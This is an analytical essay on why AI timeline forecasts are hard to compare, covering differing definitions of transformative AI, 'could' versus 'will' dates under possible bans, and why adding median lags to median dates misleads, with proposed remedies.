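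Weighting forecasts by how much one trusts them doesn't correct for differences in their definitions. Suppose two economists are both certain that AI will be able to do half of all office work in 2030 and will cause mass unemployment in 2050. A reviewer has the first economist's date for office work and the second's date for unemployment, and treats both as dates for "transformative AI". If the reviewer trusts the economists equally, the weighted average gives a 50% chance of transformative AI in 2030 and a 50% chance in 2050, even though the economists agree on both dates and are certain of them.

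A commenter on Epoch's review pointed out that some of the forecasts assumed a particular route to transformative AI, such as emulating a whole human brain in software. If brain emulation has a 10% chance of succeeding by 2050, the chance of transformative AI by any route must be at least 10%, but it could be 80%. Averaging the 10% with forecasts that cover every route wrongly lowers the result. Epoch replied that many of the other models implicitly included brain emulation, which is true but doesn't remove the problem.

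It is hard to know how much the definitions affected Epoch's results. According to another commenter, the median was 2089 for the average of the explicit models and 2045 for the average of people's judgements. The choice of method probably explains most of the 44-year gap. Models that relied on general historical patterns gave much later dates than models of how AI itself works, and one by Davidson had a median after 2100.

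This matters for Ord's case for broad timelines because he thinks people should widen their forecasts when experts persistently disagree. Disagreement is a reason to do that only if it remains after everyone has adopted the same definition. Much of his evidence doesn't depend on mixing definitions. He suggests that readers could do a lot worse than to average the forecasts of three experts, all of whom answered the same question about remote jobs. He also cites Epoch's review to show that each forecast in it has an 80% interval at least 50 years wide, which is true whatever definitions the other forecasts use.

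Another review of timeline predictions, from 2024, listed the forecasts in a table without averaging them. It gave the definitions where it could and warned readers not to compare the dates directly, though it treated most of the milestones as close enough to transformative AI to be informative. The milestones varied a great deal. For example, one forecasting tournament had asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe by a certain year that AGI exists.

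The review also notes that some forecasts can be compared without any conversion. A 2018 survey gave a median of 2068 for AI able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid for, and a 2019 survey gave 2060 for at least 90% of economically relevant tasks. The 2023 survey gave 2047 for *every* task, and also required AI to be better and cheaper than people. The hardest milestone had the earliest date, so the definitions can't explain why the 2023 date was earlier. The gap would presumably have been even larger if all three surveys had used the same definition.

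Sarma and colleagues go furthest in separating the things that people forecast. They distinguish three stages:

- *Capability existence*, when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- *Operational deployment*, when widely used products or working practices include it.
- *The onset of societal transformation*, when it measurably affects things like productivity, employment or national security on a large scale.

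Computer scientists usually forecast when AI will reach a capability, and economists forecast when it will affect the economy, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Factories gained from electricity two to four decades after they first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI, since software spreads quickly and capable AI might help with its own adoption.

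They conclude that definitions explain some but not all of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Experts can also disagree on a precise question. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

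Their explanation for the early Metaculus dates is less convincing. They argue that a forecasting site has to choose concrete criteria, which are narrower than most ideas of AGI and therefore easier to meet. That is true only if the broader idea includes everything on the site's list. Metaculus's question about general AI requires a robot to assemble a model car, and AI could automate every office job without being able to do that. Concrete criteria can therefore make a date too late as well as too early, depending on the definition they stand in for.

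The review also mixes up two definitions of high-level machine intelligence. In the summary, the term means machines that outperform humans at every task, which is close to what the survey asked. In a later chapter, it means AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person, and the review uses this easier definition when it reports the 69-year gap between the survey's answers about tasks and occupations. The easier definition makes the gap look more reasonable than it was, because we would expect AI to do most jobs adequately long before it could do every job better and more cheaply. Language models wrote most of the review's text, and its human authors list conflated concepts and inconsistent terminology among the errors they had to correct in the drafts, but they seem to have missed this one.

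### When AI could exist and when it will

Two forecasters can agree on a threshold and still forecast different things if one gives the date when people *could* build such AI and the other gives the date when it *will* exist. Wiblin lists forecasting "could" instead of "will" among the mistakes that Ord sees most often. Ord worries that many forecasters assume business as usual without saying so. If governments banned the technology and 2040 passed without it, those forecasters could say they hadn't been wrong because companies could have built it, and nobody would be able to check whether that was true.

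Wiblin told Ord in the 80,000 Hours interview that he cares about the "could" date, when such AI becomes feasible, because it sets a deadline for working out how to build it safely, or for countries to agree on whether to build it at all. Ord replied that which date matters depends on the decision. For example, an alignment researcher might be choosing between improving today's methods and looking for a fundamentally different approach that would take ten years. If a ban would give her those ten years, she should count the chance of a ban in favour of the slower project.

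Ord is right about the researcher, but Wiblin's date is better for anyone campaigning for the ban, because a "will" date already includes the chance that the campaign succeeds. If campaigners saw a late date and relaxed, the ban would become less likely and the date would be wrong.

"Will" forecasts are easier to check, but they can turn out right for the wrong reason. If a treaty stops AI development in 2031, a forecaster who gave a late date because she thought the technology was very difficult will look wise in 2040, even if companies were a month from building it when the treaty took effect.

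The two kinds of forecast are easy to convert if a ban would be permanent and is equally likely however soon AI becomes feasible. Let *b* be the probability of the ban. Then, for any date *t*:

P(AI exists by *t*) = (1 − *b*) × P(AI could exist by *t*)

The median of the "will" forecast is the date by which thechance that transformative AI exists reaches 50%. With a 10% chance of a ban, the chance that it *could* exist by that date must be 0.5 / 0.9, or 55.6%. The "will" median is therefore the 55.6th percentile of the "could" forecast.

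How many years this adds depends on how quickly the probability is rising at that point. Take the invented forecaster who had to give a journalist a single year, and suppose that her distribution is for when AI *could* exist. Her median falls in 2032, but after that the probability rises slowly, from 54% at the end of 2032 to 74% at the end of 2040. If it rises evenly within each period, a permanent ban has these effects:

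| Chance of a permanent ban | 10% chance that AI exists by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mid-2028 | Spring 2032 | End of 2060 |
| 10% | August 2028 | August 2033 | Never |
| 30% | December 2028 | December 2039 | Never |
| 50% | May 2029 | Never | Never |

A 10% chance of a ban hardly changes the early end of the interval and moves the median by about 15 months, but it removes the 90% mark, because the chance of AI ever existing can't rise above 90%. Two people with similar medians can therefore have very different upper limits because only one of them allowed for a ban. Wiblin similarly pointed out that when a forecaster leaves some probability for very late dates, readers can't tell whether she is allowing for AI that needs enormous computing power or for a war that destroys civilisation.

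Ord's own, slightly different estimate is at least a 10% chance that a decision not to build transformative AI will keep it from arriving by 2040. He would also want future generations to be free to lift a moratorium. Lifting the ban would not change the median as long as the ban lasted past the median date. If the ban in the second row of the table ended in 2045, the median would still be August 2033. But the 90% mark would return to the end of 2060, since AI that became feasible during the ban could arrive once it was over. It might arrive even sooner if, as Wiblin fears, companies kept accumulating chips during a moratorium and then caught up quickly.

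The assumption that the ban is equally likely at any speed of progress is more doubtful. Ord suggests that by 2035 there could be double-digit unemployment and strong public feeling about AI, which would make a ban more likely if AI took a long time to arrive. But rapid progress might also frighten governments into acting. If the whole 10% fell on futures in which AI would have become feasible after the "could" median, the "will" median would be the same as the "could" median. If it all fell on futures before that, the "will" median would be the 60th percentile of the "could" forecast. For the forecaster in the table, the "will" median could therefore be anywhere from spring 2032 to spring 2035.

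### Adding a lag to a date

To compare forecasts for different thresholds, people often take the median for the first threshold and add a typical lag. The result can be badly wrong, because medians don't add the way averages do.

Suppose that AI will cross the first threshold in 2028, 2031 or 2040, and that the second will follow after 0, 3 or 12 years. All of these are equally likely, and knowing the date reveals nothing about the lag. The median date is 2031 and the median lag is 3 years, so it is tempting to say that the median for the second threshold is 2034. There are nine equally likely results:

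| First threshold | No lag | 3-year lag | 12-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2028 | 2031 | 2040 |
| 2031 | 2031 | 2034 | 2043 |
| 2040 | 2040 | 2043 | 2052 |

In order, the nine dates are 2028, 2031, 2031, 2034, 2040, 2040, 2043, 2043 and 2052. The median is 2040, six years later than the simple sum, which gives 2034. The chance that AI has crossed the second threshold by the end of 2034 is only four in nine.

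The sum is too early because the result falls after 2034 if either AI is slow to reach the first threshold or the lag is long, and the probability of at least one of these is five in nine. The averages do add up: the average first date is 2033, the average lag is 5 years, and the average of the nine results is 2038. But averages are little help with real timelines, which have no average if they include any chance of "never".

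The combined forecast changes if the lag depends on the date. If the earliest arrival always comes with the shortest lag and the latest with the longest, the possible results are 2028, 2034 and 2052. The median is then 2034, and the simple sum is right. If the earliest arrival always comes with the longest lag and the latest with none, the results are 2040, 2034 and 2040. The median is 2040 again, but the range shrinks from 24 years to six. Other relationships between the date and the lag can produce a median as early as 2031 or as late as 2043. Someone who knows only the separate forecasts for the date and the lag can't tell which relationship is correct.

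Subtracting the median lag from the median date for the second threshold can also give the wrong median for the first. Here, subtracting the three-year median lag from 2040 gives 2037, but the median for the first threshold was 2031. Even when the lag is independent of the first date, it is correlated with the second, since a late second date often means that the lag was long.

Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was December 2030, so adding one to three years puts AI that meets Ord's definition between the end of 2031 and the end of 2033. That is reasonable if early arrival tends to come with a short lag, as it does in the AI Futures Project's model. If the arrival date and the lag are unrelated, Kokotajlo's median for Ord's event could be several years later, because both his TED-AI forecast and his views on what follows have long tails. The difference in definitions would then explain more of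 the gap between Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts.

### Making forecasts easier to compare

The simplest remedy is for each forecaster to give dates for several milestones. Ord praises the AI Futures Project for giving forecasts for about four versions of the question and showing how they change. Its members' dates are harder to confuse with one another than single dates for "AGI" are. Lifland has also published reasons for his revisions, so readers can see that he changed his forecast rather than the question he was answering. For example, his median for TED-AI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the group had corrected its model.

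It would help even more if several people dated the same set of milestones. If Ord gave a date for TED-AI, readers could see how much of his disagreement with Kokotajlo is about definitions without having to estimate a lag. But forecasters should see all the questions together so they can notice if their answers conflict, as the AI researchers' answers about tasks and occupations did.

Forecasters should also state their conditions. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, because officials want to know what difference their choices would make. Ord's complaint is a reason to make these conditions specific. People can check whether "there is no treaty limiting training runs before 2035", but a condition like "if things go normally" lets a forecaster explain away any mistake. A forecast that assumes no treaty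 can't be scored if there is one, so the forecaster should also give the probability of a treaty and an overall "will" forecast that covers both cases.

Publishing the whole distribution makes the other conversions possible, because readers can't find the 55.6th percentile of a forecast that gives only one year. It also makes readers less likely to confuse the most likely year with the median, as many readers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) did. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Even with the full distribution, a reader can still change the definition of what is being forecast, as Ord did when he called Kokotajlo's distribution a forecast of transformative AI.

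When forecasters haven't done any of this, readers can still compare changes over time. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts have moved earlier under many different definitions, and they trust this direction more than any particular date. This comparison works only if the question in each series stays the same. Even then, the sizes of the changes aren't comparable across definitions. In the survey, the forecast for tasks shifted by 13 years and the forecast for occupations by 48.

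Comparable forecasts may still all be wrong, so forecasters' track records also matter. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the past 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to give less weight to late dates for capability thresholds. They are much weaker evidence about effect thresholds, because someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about how soon hospitals will use it.

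The most neglected remedy is to forecast the lags themselves. A forecaster could estimate the time from TED-AI to a doubling of the rate of scientific progress, first supposing that TED-AI arrives in 2028 and then that it arrives in 2040. The two estimates would show whether she expects a later arrival to mean a longer or a shorter lag, which separate medians for the two milestones don't show. Other people could then combine her lags with their own dates for TED-AI.

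Lags are hard to estimate before anyone has seen one, but people could start checking lag forecasts as soon as AI crossed the first threshold. If TED-AI arrived in 2028 and science was still advancing at its usual speed in 2030, a forecast of a six-month lag would be wrong, whatever date it gave for TED-AI.
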